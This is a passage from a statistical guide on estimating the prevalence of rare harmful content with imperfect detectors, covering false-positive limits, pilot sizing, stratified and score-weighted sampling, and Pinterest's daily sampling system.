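A better approach is to find the largest false-positive rate f that could plausibly produce a sample with no false positives. The probability of no false positives among n₀ negatives is (1 − f)^n₀, or about e^(−n₀f) when f is small. This probability falls to 5% when n₀f = −ln(0.05), or 2.996, so the 95% upper limit for f is about 3/n₀. This is called the rule of three. The 50 conversations in *Who's in Charge?* could show at best that f was below about 6%.

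Showing that f is below 0.01% takes 30,000 negatives with no false positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this would limit false positives to about a tenth of all flags, which is roughly the threshold for correction under Pinterest's rule of thumb. Such a result could therefore justify publishing the rate for a harm of that prevalence without correcting for false positives, though it might still need adjusting for recall.

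A clean run of that length is unlikely unless the detector is much better than the limit. With a true f of 0.01%, it happens only 5% of the time, and an 80% chance requires an f of about one in 134,000. If false positives do appear, the same reasoning gives a higher limit:

| False positives observed | 95% upper limit for f | Negatives to show f is below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n₀ | 30,000 |
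| 1 | 4.7/n₀ | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n₀ | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n₀ | 105,000 |

A team that finds one false positive in its first 30,000 labeled negatives can keep labeling, but it must still count that false positive. If it started again after each false positive until it got a sample with none, the 5% error rate would no longer hold. Even extending the sample once gives the detector a second chance to pass, so it is better to choose the sample size and the permitted number of false positives in advance.

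The rule of three also supplies numbers for the cells with asterisks. There f is so far below the prevalence that its exact value hardly matters, and it is enough to show that f is smaller than the permitted error, which is about εθr. A clean sample does this when 3/n₀ ≤ εθr, or

n₀ ≥ 3 / (εθr)

With ε at 0.5 and r at 90%, this is about 670 negatives for a prevalence of 1% and 6,700 for 0.1%. Those numbers should replace the 19, 190 and 1,900 in the table. Adding a margin is sensible, because a detector with an f of 0.01% has only an even chance of making no errors on 6,700 negatives. The requirement here grows with 1/θ instead of 1/θ², so measuring rare harms takes far fewer labels when the detector is nearly perfect.

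### Planning when f is unknown

The formula requires a value for f, which the labels are supposed to estimate, so teams usually run a pilot first. Reviewers label a modest number of negatives, and the team calculates an upper limit for f from the errors found. It then uses that limit in the formula to get the full sample size. The pilot labels count toward the total if they come from the same population.

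Suppose a pilot of 2,000 negatives contains 20 false positives. The estimate is 1%, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.45%. Using the upper limit in the formula gives 280,000 negatives instead of 192,000. The extra labels protect against a pilot that contains unusually few false positives by chance. If the true f is 1%, about one pilot in ten would contain 14 or fewer. A team that found 14 and planned with the resulting 0.7% estimate would label about 134,000 negatives and end up with a tolerance of 60% instead of 50%.

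A smaller pilot requires a larger safety margin in the planned sample. With five false positives among 500 negatives, the estimate is still 1%, but the upper limit is 2.1% and the planned sample grows to about 410,000. A team can reduce unnecessary labeling by working in batches and recalculating n₀ as its estimate of f improves.

Pilots in medical research are often much smaller because the conditions studied are more common. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) studied algorithms that identify patients with a disease from electronic health records. It simulated 162 scenarios with a prevalence of 5%, 10% or 20%. Each scenario had a total of 150 to 400 chart reviews, of which the first 50, 100 or 150 were the pilot. The pilot results determined how the remaining reviews were divided among groups of patients, but only if the projected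 improvement in variance exceeded about 9%. This threshold is useful because a small pilot can suggest a better allocation by chance. For a detector with f at 1%, though, a pilot of 150 negatives would contain an average of only 1.5 false positives, which is too few to guide the allocation.

The flagged rate of ordinary traffic, p, can also serve as the planning value for f, and measuring it takes only computing time, with no labels. Since p − f = θ(r − f), p is an upper bound on f as long as the detector flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. In the running example, using 1.089% as the planning value gives about 209,000 negatives, only 9% more than necessary. This bound is tighter than the one from the pilot of 2,000.

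Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) give an example of the same logic in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen*. A test wrongly flags 5 of 100 known negatives, which suggests a false-positive rate f of 5%, but only 10 of 1,000 people surveyed test positive. An f of 5% would have produced about 50 positives even if nobody had the disease. When they estimated all the rates together, the average specificity (1 − f) compatible with the data rose from 94.1% to 96.1%.

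The ceiling is most useful when false positives make up most of the flags. If f were 0.01% and the prevalence 0.1%, the flagged rate would be 0.1%, ten times the true f, and a pilot would be much more informative. The ceiling also holds only if the detector has the same false-positive rate on the validation set as on the traffic. A set of unusually difficult negatives could have an f above the flagged rate.

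A poor guess at the prevalence, θ, affects the number of negatives needed more than a poor guess at f, because the formula squares θ. If a team plans for a prevalence of 0.1% and the true value is 0.05%, its 192,000 negatives give a tolerance of 100%, and reaching 50% would take about 770,000.

### Dividing the budget between negatives and positives

Some of the labels must go to positives to estimate recall. For a fixed total of n₀ negative and n₁ positive labels, the part of the variance that depends on the split is A/n₀ + B/n₁, where A = (1 − θ)² f(1 − f) and B = θ² r(1 − r). Moving one label from positives to negatives reduces the first term by about A/n₀² and increases the second by about B/n₁². These changes are equal at the best split, so n₀/n₁ = √(A/B), which gives the earlier figure of about 330 negatives per positive. With 192,000 negatives, the best number of positives is about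 580.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a plain random sample contains 999 negatives per positive, and its variance is only about 0.4% higher than at the best split. A random sample with 192,000 negatives would also contain about 192 positives, enough to estimate recall within about four percentage points. Even 50 positives would be enough for a tolerance of 50%, since the error in recall would widen the total error to only about 51%.

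The shortcut that Lee and colleagues use, with the flagged rate in place of the prevalence, is their Proposition 5.2, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. If harmful items are the positive class, it reads

n₀/n₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √κ, where κ = f/(1 − r)

The shortcut gives 29 to one instead of the exact 330 to one almost entirely because it uses p; with θ instead, it would give 316 to one. Replacing the prevalence θ with the flagged rate p is reasonable when the two are close, as they can be when a good judge marks answers that are often correct. When the harm is rare, a specificity close to 1 isn't enough to make them close, because the false-positive rate f must also be small compared with θ.

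The shortcut would raise the variance by only about 3%, but it could waste a lot of reviewing. Out of 200,000 labels, it assigns about 6,700 to positives, while the exact formula assigns 600. Finding 6,700 harmful items in random traffic would require reading about 6.7 million items.

Lee and colleagues build the shortcut into a pilot procedure:

1. Label a small pilot from each class, for example ten positives and ten negatives.
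2. Estimate sensitivity and specificity after adding one correct and one incorrect answer to each class, so that neither estimate can be exactly 1.
3. Calculate κ from these estimates, and combine it with the flagged rate to get the split.
4. Label the rest of the budget accordingly, keeping at least the pilot number in each class.

In simulations with 200 labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the procedure gave shorter intervals than an even split. When the false-positive rate f is 30%, ten pilot negatives contain about three false positives, which give some information about f. When f is 1%, nine pilots in ten contain no false positives, and the added answers then make the estimate of f 1/12, or 8.3%. If nine of the ten positives are flagged, the procedure arrives at about 64 negatives per positive. That is closer to the best ratio than the shortcut gives with the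 true rates, but only because overestimating f partly offsets the error from using p for θ. For rare harms, the exact formula with a planning value for θ is safer.

The choice is harder in medical surveys because every test used on the public is one fewer for validation. Larremore and colleagues searched for the best way to divide 1,000 tests when prevalence is about 15%, sensitivity 93% and specificity 98%. They found that about a third should go to validation, with at least twice as many used on known negatives as on known positives. In another example, with the survey fixed at 500 people, doubling the validation tests from 100 to 200 narrowed the prevalence interval by 24%.

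The variance formula gives nearly the same division. Extended to three samples, the argument above implies that each sample's size should be proportional to the square root of the variance it would contribute if it held a single test. For the paper's example, this gives about 700 survey tests, 230 negatives and 70 positives. If scoring an item cost as much as labeling one, the budget in the running example should be split almost equally between scored items and labeled negatives, with about 0.15% for positives. Scoring is far cheaper than labeling, so nearly all the money should go to labels.

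### When it is cheaper to count harms directly

A team that can label 192,000 items should first consider labeling a random sample and using the fraction that is harmful to estimate the prevalence, θ. The variance of that estimate is θ(1 − θ)/n, so it requires about 1.96²/(ε²θ) labels. Dobi and colleagues use the same calculation to set the effective size of Pinterest's daily samples. At ε = 0.5 and a prevalence of 0.1%, it gives about 15,400 labels, about one-twelfth of the number the correction requires.

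The direct sample would contain only about 15 harmful items, so the interval is lopsided. If reviewers found exactly 15, an exact calculation would put the prevalence between about 0.055% and 0.16%. The estimate is rough, but it does not depend on the detector.

Counting harms directly has a larger advantage when harms are rarer. Its variance shrinks in proportion to the prevalence θ, while the squared tolerance shrinks with θ², so the number of labels grows with 1/θ. The variance caused by false positives doesn't shrink with θ, so the number of negatives needed to correct a detector grows with 1/θ². At a prevalence of 0.01%, counting directly takes about 154,000 labels, and correcting a detector with a false-positive rate f of 1% takes 19.2 million negatives.

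The break-even false-positive rate of about 0.07% in the previous section follows from Proposition 6.1 of Lee and colleagues. A random sample of m labels contains about (1 − θ)m harmless items and θm harmful ones. With these class sizes in the variance formula, and unlimited scored traffic, the correction does better than the direct count when

θ(1 − θ)(r − f)² ≥ (1 − θ)f(1 − f) + θr(1 − r)

When θ and f are both small, this simplifies to θr² ≥ f + θr(1 − r). Solving for f gives an approximate break-even point:

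f ≤ θ · r(2r − 1)

At 90% recall, the limit is about 0.72 times the prevalence, and f in the running example is 14 times higher. The limit falls to 0.28 times the prevalence at 70% recall and to zero at 50%. Below 50% recall, even a detector with no false positives does worse than counting directly, because the sample contains too few harmful items to estimate recall well enough.

Even a false-positive rate of zero would save fewer labels than the formula implies, unless the team has another source of positives. With f at zero and recall at 90%, the variance is one-ninth of the direct count's, which in principle reduces the labels needed from 15,400 to about 1,700. But a random sample of 1,700 would contain only about two harmful items, too few to estimate recall.

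The simplified condition applies to large samples. Lee and colleagues also give a version for a finite number of labels, with a safety margin in case the sample contains too few items of one class. Its guarantee applies only when that margin is smaller than the prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this requires more than about 1.8 million labels, so the large-sample condition is the practical one for planning.

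If a judge is equally accurate on both classes, its accuracy must exceed 85.4% for the correction to win at any prevalence at all. At 90% accuracy, it wins when the prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. None of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. They also used AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the four judges they evaluated on that benchmark, met the condition there.

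These results show that the outcome depends on the task as well as the judge, but they provide little evidence about any particular harm detector. Both benchmarks are based on which of two answers people prefer, and people often disagree about that. A detector for a clearly defined harm may have far fewer false positives than those judges, but it must meet a much stricter limit when the harm is rare. A team can check its own case by comparing f with 0.72 times the prevalence, or with the equivalent figure for its detector's recall.

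Reviewers can also combine direct counting with a detector. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed to reach a target precision when LLM ratings supplement them. It treats expert ratings as the standard in areas that involve normative judgment, such as safety assessment. Reviewers can also label flagged and unflagged items at different rates, which takes far fewer labels than a random sample or the correction.

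Using a validation set can take fewer labels than direct sampling if the same set is reused for many measurements. The 192,000 negatives equal about 12 direct samples of 15,400, so a team that measures the same harm every week would break even in about three months, provided that f stays the same. However, the weekly estimates would all share the error in f, unlike estimates from separate direct samples.

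## Labeling flagged and unflagged items separately

Labeling flagged items is a more efficient way to estimate the false-positive rate, f, than labeling a random sample of harmless items. The detector passes about 99% of harmless items, and every false positive is among the items it flags. Since the detector's output is known for every item, reviewers can label the flagged items directly to find out how many flags are false. In the running example, this reduces the labeling needed to estimate f by a factor of about a thousand.

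### Estimating f from the flags

Let φ be the precision of the flags. False positives then make up a share p(1 − φ) of all items, which must equal the f(1 − θ) in the formula for the flagged rate. Solving for f gives

f = p(1 − φ) / (1 − θ)

In the running example, the detector flags 1.089% of items and 8.26% of the flags are correct, so f is 1.089% × 0.9174 / 0.999, or 1%.

If the detector has scored enough items, p is almost exact and nearly all the error comes from φ. With n labeled flagged items, the variance of φ is φ(1 − φ)/n, and the variance of f is p²φ(1 − φ) / [n(1 − θ)²]. Since pφ = rθ and p(1 − φ) = f(1 − θ), this simplifies to

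Var(f̂) = rθf / [n(1 − θ)] ≈ rθf / n

With n₀ random negatives, the variance is f(1 − f)/n₀, or about f/n₀. The two variances are equal when n₀/n is about 1/(rθ), which is 1/0.0009, or roughly 1,100. Labeling about 175 flagged items therefore gives the same precision as labeling 192,000 random negatives, and takes about three hours instead of 3,200.

The gain is so large because the flagged rate is already known, and it limits f to at most 1.089%. Reviewers only have to estimate how much of the flagged rate comes from harm, which is 0.09 percentage points. A sample of 175 flags gives that estimate a standard error of about 25%, or 0.023 points, and the error in f is the same size. Reviewers who label random negatives have to estimate the whole 1%, so they need a relative error of 2.3% to match that precision.

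The advantage is larger for rarer harms. At a prevalence of 0.01%, about 1,750 flagged labels replace 19.2 million negatives, because the number of flagged labels grows with 1/θ and the number of negatives grows with 1/θ².

The saving does not extend to recall. In *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity*, McNamee (2002) studied designs in which a cheap test classifies everyone and an expensive one checks a subsample. She found that, compared with a simple random sample, these designs can reduce the variance by at most 1 − P for specificity and P for sensitivity (recall), where P is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, those limits are 99.9% and 0.1%.

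The limit for sensitivity seems too strict for weak tests. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, calculated how many people need the expensive test to estimate sensitivity. Compared with checking positives and negatives at the same rate, checking extra test positives reduced that number by about 50% when sensitivity was 0.3, but by almost nothing when it was above 0.8. In the running example, the best split saves about 5% compared with a random sample. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows that random sampling takes many labels to estimate sensitivity when harmful items are rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points takes about 35 harmful items, or 35,000 random labels.

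*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast. The researchers used LLMs to look for benchmark flaws, such as broken tools, in transcripts of AI agents taking the tests. Within each benchmark, they sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each, and weighted each label by the number of transcripts it represented. For one tool-failure scanner, people reviewed 167 of 895 transcripts. The estimated specificity was 0.89 (interval 0.88 to 0.90), but the estimated sensitivity was 0.74 (interval 0.42 to 1.00).

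Measuring an 11% false-positive rate to within one percentage point would normally take about 3,800 random negatives. But the narrow interval applies only to those 895 transcripts. Even if people had labeled all of them, the false-positive rate for transcripts in general would have been uncertain by about two points.

### Conditions for using flagged items

The labeled flags must be a random sample of all the flags in the pool, not just the ones users reported or those with the highest scores. Suppose a team labels only high-scoring flags and finds that 16% are harmful, when 8% of all flags are. Its estimate of f would be 0.92% instead of 1%. If the team used that estimate to correct a flagged rate of 1.089% in another population, the estimated prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly double the true value.

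Sampling some kinds of flags more heavily is fine if the labels are weighted to compensate. The weighting matters when false positives cluster. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners for leaked answers flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because its tasks involve looking for hidden information. An estimate of f from that benchmark's flags alone would be badly wrong for the other benchmarks. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items with the same sampling probabilities they use for the metric itself, because convenience samples can misstate the error rates when hard items get more views.

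The flagged rate, p, must also come from the same pool as the labeled flags and be measured on enough items. To keep the prevalence estimate within 50%, the standard error of f can be at most 0.023 percentage points. The standard error of p alone is 0.033 points with 100,000 scored items and 0.003 points with 10 million.

Finally, the pool needs a low prevalence. The formula for f divides by 1 − θ, where θ is the pool's prevalence. θ may be unknown, and leaving out the divisor understates f by a fraction θ. In the running example, this error alone would exceed the permitted half-width of 0.0445 points if θ were above about 4.5%. A higher prevalence also increases the number of labels needed. If 1% of the pool were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same half-width for f would take about 1,760 labels of flagged items instead of 175.

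If a pool contains no harm, every flag is false, so f equals the flagged rate and no labels are needed. The pre-pandemic blood samples that Rosin and colleagues used to validate an antibody test were such a pool.

### When the pool is the deployment itself

Suppose the labeled flags come from the same traffic whose prevalence the team wants to know. False positives account for p(1 − φ) of that traffic, which is the f(1 − θ) in the equation p = rθ + f(1 − θ). Subtracting them leaves pφ = rθ, so

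θ = pφ / r

The prevalence is the flagged rate times the precision of the flags, divided by recall. This formula doesn't include the false-positive rate. In the running example, 1.089% × 8.26% gives 0.09% of traffic as detected harm, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.1%. Calculating the false-positive rate f first and then using it in the correction would give the same answer with more steps.

With 175 flagged labels, the estimate has a 95% interval of plus or minus 49% if recall is known exactly. If the assumed recall is wrong, the estimate is off by the same factor. With a true recall of 45%, half the assumed value, the prevalence would be 0.2%. The flagged labels can't reveal this error because the detector caught every harmful item among them, so recall calculated from those items would always be 100%.

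So f is mainly worth estimating if the team will use it for another population. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* (Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues) describes such a case at Amazon, which uses classifiers to find errors in product listings. People audit a sample at the start of each measurement cycle to estimate a classifier's true- and false-positive rates. For the rest of the cycle, the team applies those rates to new predictions without further audits, assuming the rates have not changed.

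Carrying f forward makes sense when nobody can review the new items, perhaps because the conversations are private or the metric has to be ready within hours. Otherwise, a team can label about 175 new flags each period instead of assuming f is stable. The team would still need a value for recall, which is much harder to remeasure.

### Dividing labels between the two strata

To avoid borrowing a value for recall, reviewers must label some unflagged items too. Survey statisticians call groups that are sampled at different rates strata. If m is the share of unflagged items that are harmful, the prevalence is the sum of detected and missed harm:

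θ = pφ + (1 − p)m

In the running example, the two terms are 0.09% and 0.01%. With n_F flagged and n_U unflagged labels, the variance of the estimate is

p²φ(1 − φ)/n_F + (1 − p)²m(1 − m)/n_U

Neyman allocation minimizes this for a fixed number of labels. It assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's share of traffic times the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 0.01089 × 0.275 = 0.0030 for the flagged stratum and 0.989 × 0.01005 = 0.0099 for the unflagged stratum. Flagged items therefore get about 23% of the labels, although they are about 1% of traffic.

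The total number of labels is the square of the sum of these products, divided by the permitted variance. For a tolerance of plus or minus 50%, that is 0.0129² / (0.0005/1.96)², or about 2,600 labels. Roughly 600 go to flagged items and 2,000 to unflagged ones. A plain random sample would need 15,400 labels for the same tolerance.

Almost all of this reduction in labels comes from sampling flagged and unflagged items at different rates. If reviewers labeled a random sample and used the detector's output only to weight the results, they would still need about 14,200 labels. A random sample of that size would contain only about 155 flagged items, so much of the uncertainty about φ would remain.

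The strict threshold that suits the correction is a poor choice for this design, because recall matters more here than a low f. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total only from 2,600 labels to about 1,800, so it helps much less than it does with the correction. If a more lenient threshold raised recall to 99% and f to 5%, the correction would need more than four times as many negatives as before, but the two-stratum design would need only about 1,600 labels.

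### Two-phase surveys in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this design a two-phase survey. Everyone takes a cheap screening test, and a subsample gets a full diagnosis. Shrout and Newman (1989) worked out the best design for rare disorders when everyone who screens positive must be diagnosed. They found that the value of screening depends on its cost relative to diagnosis. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) adds that two-phase surveys are "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds", but can be worthwhile when researchers also want to find cases for a later study or for treatment.

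That doubt matters little for automated detectors. Under Shrout and Newman's rule, a screening test with the running example's error rates lowers the total cost whenever screening a person costs less than about half as much as diagnosing them. Scoring an item usually costs a tiny fraction of what a human label does. The design also finds more cases, since 600 labeled items from the flagged group would include about 50 harmful ones, compared with 15 in a random sample of 15,400.

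Content moderators may already review every flag, which parallels the requirement to diagnose every screen positive. If they do, φ is known and the entire sampling budget can go to unflagged items.

With only two strata, the estimate is a weighted sum. More detailed screening results allow several methods, such as predicting the missing diagnoses or reweighting the known ones. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared these methods and preferred a semiparametric efficient estimator, which was more robust than the others and about as precise. They used it to estimate the prevalence of depression among adolescents.

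Weighting corrects for unequal sampling rates, but not for reviewers' mistakes. In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) simulated platforms where both the classifier and the human moderators made errors. Targeted sampling could greatly reduce variance, but could also introduce bias when error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the prevalence.

### Why 2,000 unflagged labels are too few

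The figure of 2,600 labels is misleading because only about one unflagged item in 10,000 is harmful. The 2,000 unflagged labels would therefore contain 0.2 harmful items on average. About 82% of such samples would contain none and give a prevalence estimate of 0.09%. Each unflagged label represents 0.05% of traffic, so one harmful item would raise the estimate to 0.14%, and two would raise it to 0.19%.

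Neyman allocation minimizes the average squared error, but an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors also assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. When reviewers find no missed harms, the estimated variance of the unflagged stratum is zero, and the resulting interval, about 0.066% to 0.114%, assumes the detector missed nothing.

If a sample of 2,000 unflagged items contains no harm, the 95% upper limit on missed harm, by the rule of three, is 3/2,000, or 0.15% of traffic, which is higher than the prevalence itself. With detected harm at 0.09% of traffic, recall could be as low as 38%.

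The problem is worse for better detectors, as the following allocations for a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a tolerance of 50% show:

| Recall | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Harmful items expected among the unflagged labels | Upper limit on missed harm if none are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 300 | 0.003 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 600 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.15% |
| 70% | 800 | 5,300 | 1.6 | 0.06% |
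| 50% | 800 | 8,400 | 4.2 | 0.04% |

The allocation formula uses the planned recall as if it were correct. If a team assumes that its detector misses almost nothing, the formula assigns very few labels to checking that assumption.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check mainly the people who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients puts the scan's sensitivity at 50/55, or 91%. This error is known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which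 had verification bias that their authors had not recognized.

Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%, and the estimated prevalence is 117/500, or 23%, which matches a two-stratum estimate.

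But the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers in patients with normal scans. It would be 77% with two such cancers instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered that to 70%. In a heart-disease study with 32 false negatives, changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity of 65% by only three percentage points.

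Their simulations show that checking more people doesn't help if the extra checks find few missed cases. Each simulated study screened 5,000 people, and the researchers corrected the area under the ROC curve, a summary of test accuracy. When 10% of participants had the reference test, 77% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. When 60% had the test but nearly all of them had high screening scores, only 67% of the intervals did.

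### How many unflagged labels are enough

A better way to choose the number of unflagged labels is to start from the most missed harm the team can tolerate. To show that missed harm is below 0.05% of traffic (half the prevalence in the running example), reviewers need to label about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 unflagged items and find no harm in any of them.

With another 600 labels on flagged items, adding the 0.05% limit to the upper end of the interval for detected harm gives a rough interval of about 0.07% to 0.16%. A random sample of 15,400 items, 15 of them harmful, gave 0.055% to 0.16%. So the two-stratum design still needs fewer than half as many labels, but the saving is much smaller than the sixfold one that Neyman allocation suggests.

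Even 6,000 labels may be too few, because a detector with 90% recall has only a 55% chance of a clean sample, meaning one with no missed harms. Planning for one missed harm raises the number to about 9,500. A more lenient threshold can improve the chance of a clean sample of 6,000, which is about 94% at 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The clean sample still establishes a limit of 0.05%, because the limit depends on the number of unflagged labels, not on how good the detector is.

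A second detector can also help reviewers find missed harms. Epidemiologists have extended the Begg and Greenes method to several screening tests, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for three tests in a prostate cancer study. Two detectors divide the items into four strata, and the items that only the second one flags are a good place to look for the first one's misses. But most of the traffic is items that neither detector flags, and showing that at most 0.05% of them are harmful still takes about 6,000 labels.

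Meta samples more heavily from parts of Facebook and Instagram where violations are more likely, but for very rare violations its reviewers often find too few examples to estimate the prevalence. It then reports only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000 for terrorist propaganda. With simple random sampling, establishing that limit would take about 7,500 labels, none of them a violation.

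When a detector finds some of the harm, the team can also publish a lower limit on the share of traffic that is harmful. In the running example, labeling 175 flagged items is enough to show that this share is at least about 0.05%, whatever the detector's recall.

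## Sampling by detector score and using machine labels

The two-stratum design uses the detector's flag but not its score. A flagged item with a score of 0.99 is much more likely to be harmful than one just above the threshold, and an unflagged item just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one with a score near zero. Reviewers can use the score by dividing the traffic into several score bands and sampling each band at its own rate.

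### Score bands and inverse-probability weights

Suppose the detector in the running example scores a million items, and the team divides them into four bands, two above the threshold and two below it:

| Score band | Items | Harmful items | Labels | Items each label represents | Harmful labels expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 890 | 600 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| High | 10,000 | 300 | 240 | 42 | 7 |
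| Just below the threshold | 89,110 | 80 | 350 | 255 | 0.3 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 20 | 600 | 1,500 | 0.013 |

The rounded label counts come from Neyman allocation for a tolerance of plus or minus 50%. They total 1,250, less than half the 2,600 that two strata require in theory.

About 48 of the 1,250 labels would be harmful, or 3.8%, which is 38 times the true prevalence. Inverse-probability weighting removes this distortion. If an item has probability π of entering the sample, its label counts 1/π times:

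θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of items in the traffic, and yᵢ is 1 if reviewers judge item i harmful and 0 if they do not. In the highest band π is 60/890, so each label represents about 15 items. In the lowest band each label represents 1,500. If each band yields its expected number of harmful labels, the weighted counts of harmful items are 600, 300, 80 and 20, which add up to the true total of 1,000.

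Poor scores make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. A harmful item enters the sample with probability π and is then weighted by 1/π, so it contributes 1 on average. This holds as long as the team knows π for every item it labels and no item has a π of zero.

Individual estimates can still be far from that average. In about 72% of samples, reviewers would find no harm in the two lower bands. If such a sample had 40 harmful items in the highest band and 7 in the next, the estimate would be 885 harmful items, or 0.089% of traffic. One harmful item in the lowest band would add 1,500 to the estimate, more than the other 47 items combined, and raise it to 0.24% of traffic. About one sample in 75 would include such an item. The estimate for the lowest band therefore averages 1,500/75, or 20, which is the correct count, but it is far too high in a few samples and slightly too low in the rest.

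More bands also do little to rule out missed harm. If all 600 labels in the lowest band are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit on harm there of 0.5% of the band, or 0.45% of traffic. Lowering that limit to 0.05% of traffic would take about 5,400 labels in this band alone.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually waste some labels, because a few heavy ones determine most of the result. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. The usual formula, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed, needs only the weights aᵢ:

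n_eff = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

With equal weights, n_eff equals the number of labels. Three labels with weights of 1, 1 and 8 give 10²/66, or about 1.5.

For the 1,250 labels above, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 730, but a random sample would need about 15,400 labels to achieve the same 50% tolerance. The numbers differ because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to harm. It accounts for the precision lost through uneven weights but not the precision gained by finding 48 harmful items instead of one or two. A more accurate measure for prevalence is θ(1 − θ) divided by the variance of the estimate, although that variance is hard to estimate when reviewers find no harm in the low bands.

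Kish's number is still a useful warning. If it falls to a tiny fraction of the labels, a handful of items controls the estimate.

### Pinterest's daily sample

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe takes this idea further by giving every item its own sampling weight. It measures the share of views that go to violating content, so an item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as an item with one. The sampling weight is

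w = C^ν · (s^γ + c)

where C is the item's number of views that day and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. The small constant c gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. In production both exponents are 1.

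To draw m items from tens of millions, the system makes one pass through the day's log. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's sampling weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, so items with a larger w are more likely to be sampled. The system only needs to hold m items in memory at a time. An LLM then labels the sample.

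The prevalence estimate divides each sampled item's views by the item's selection probability. It then divides the sum of these values for violating items by the sum for all sampled items. Because the system stores where each item's views came from, one sample can also give the prevalence for a country or a part of the app.

Over a year of daily runs, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone at the same labeling budget. The number of labels needed does not fall by the same factor, because the sampled positives have different weights. In a simulation, using the score increased positives nearly fourfold, from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample, and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Getting an equally narrow interval without the score would have taken about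 3.4 times as many labels.

The simulation had 300,000 items, a prevalence of about 0.5% and 10,000 labels per sample. Dobi and colleagues drew 500 samples at each value of γ and found that favoring high scores helps only up to a point:

| Score exponent γ | Interval width compared with γ = 0 | Kish's effective size as a share of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
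| 4 | 1.6 | 0.01 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than when sampling ignored the score. If two items have the same views, one with a score of 0.9 is 9 times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.1 when γ is 1, and about 6,600 times as likely when γ is 4. The few low-scoring items that are sampled at γ = 4 therefore have very large weights. The estimates at γ = 4 were also too high by an average of 7.5%, which the paper attributes to the instability of a ratio that depends on so few items.

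Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that yields enough positives, while keeping Kish's number above a target. That target comes from the formula for a random sample, so it is stricter than necessary when the scores are good. The interval narrowed between γ = 0 and γ = 1 even though Kish's number fell by more than half. The number of positives in the sample is the better guide, and the paper calls it the binding quantity for rare policies.

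The same simulation tested the effect of an outdated score model. Making the scores worse at separating violations from other content widened the interval by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the prevalence. The problem was visible in the share of positives in the sample, which fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but not in Kish's number, which barely changed. When Pinterest updates its score model, it compares estimates from samples drawn with the old and new scores. The estimates have differed mainly in the width of their intervals.

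With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. A harm with a prevalence of 0.1% would be harder to track. Even if the sampling raised the share of positives elevenfold, 10,000 labels would include only about 110 positives, and the smallest detectable weekly change would be about 14% at best by the paper's planning formula.

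### Adapting the sampling as labels arrive

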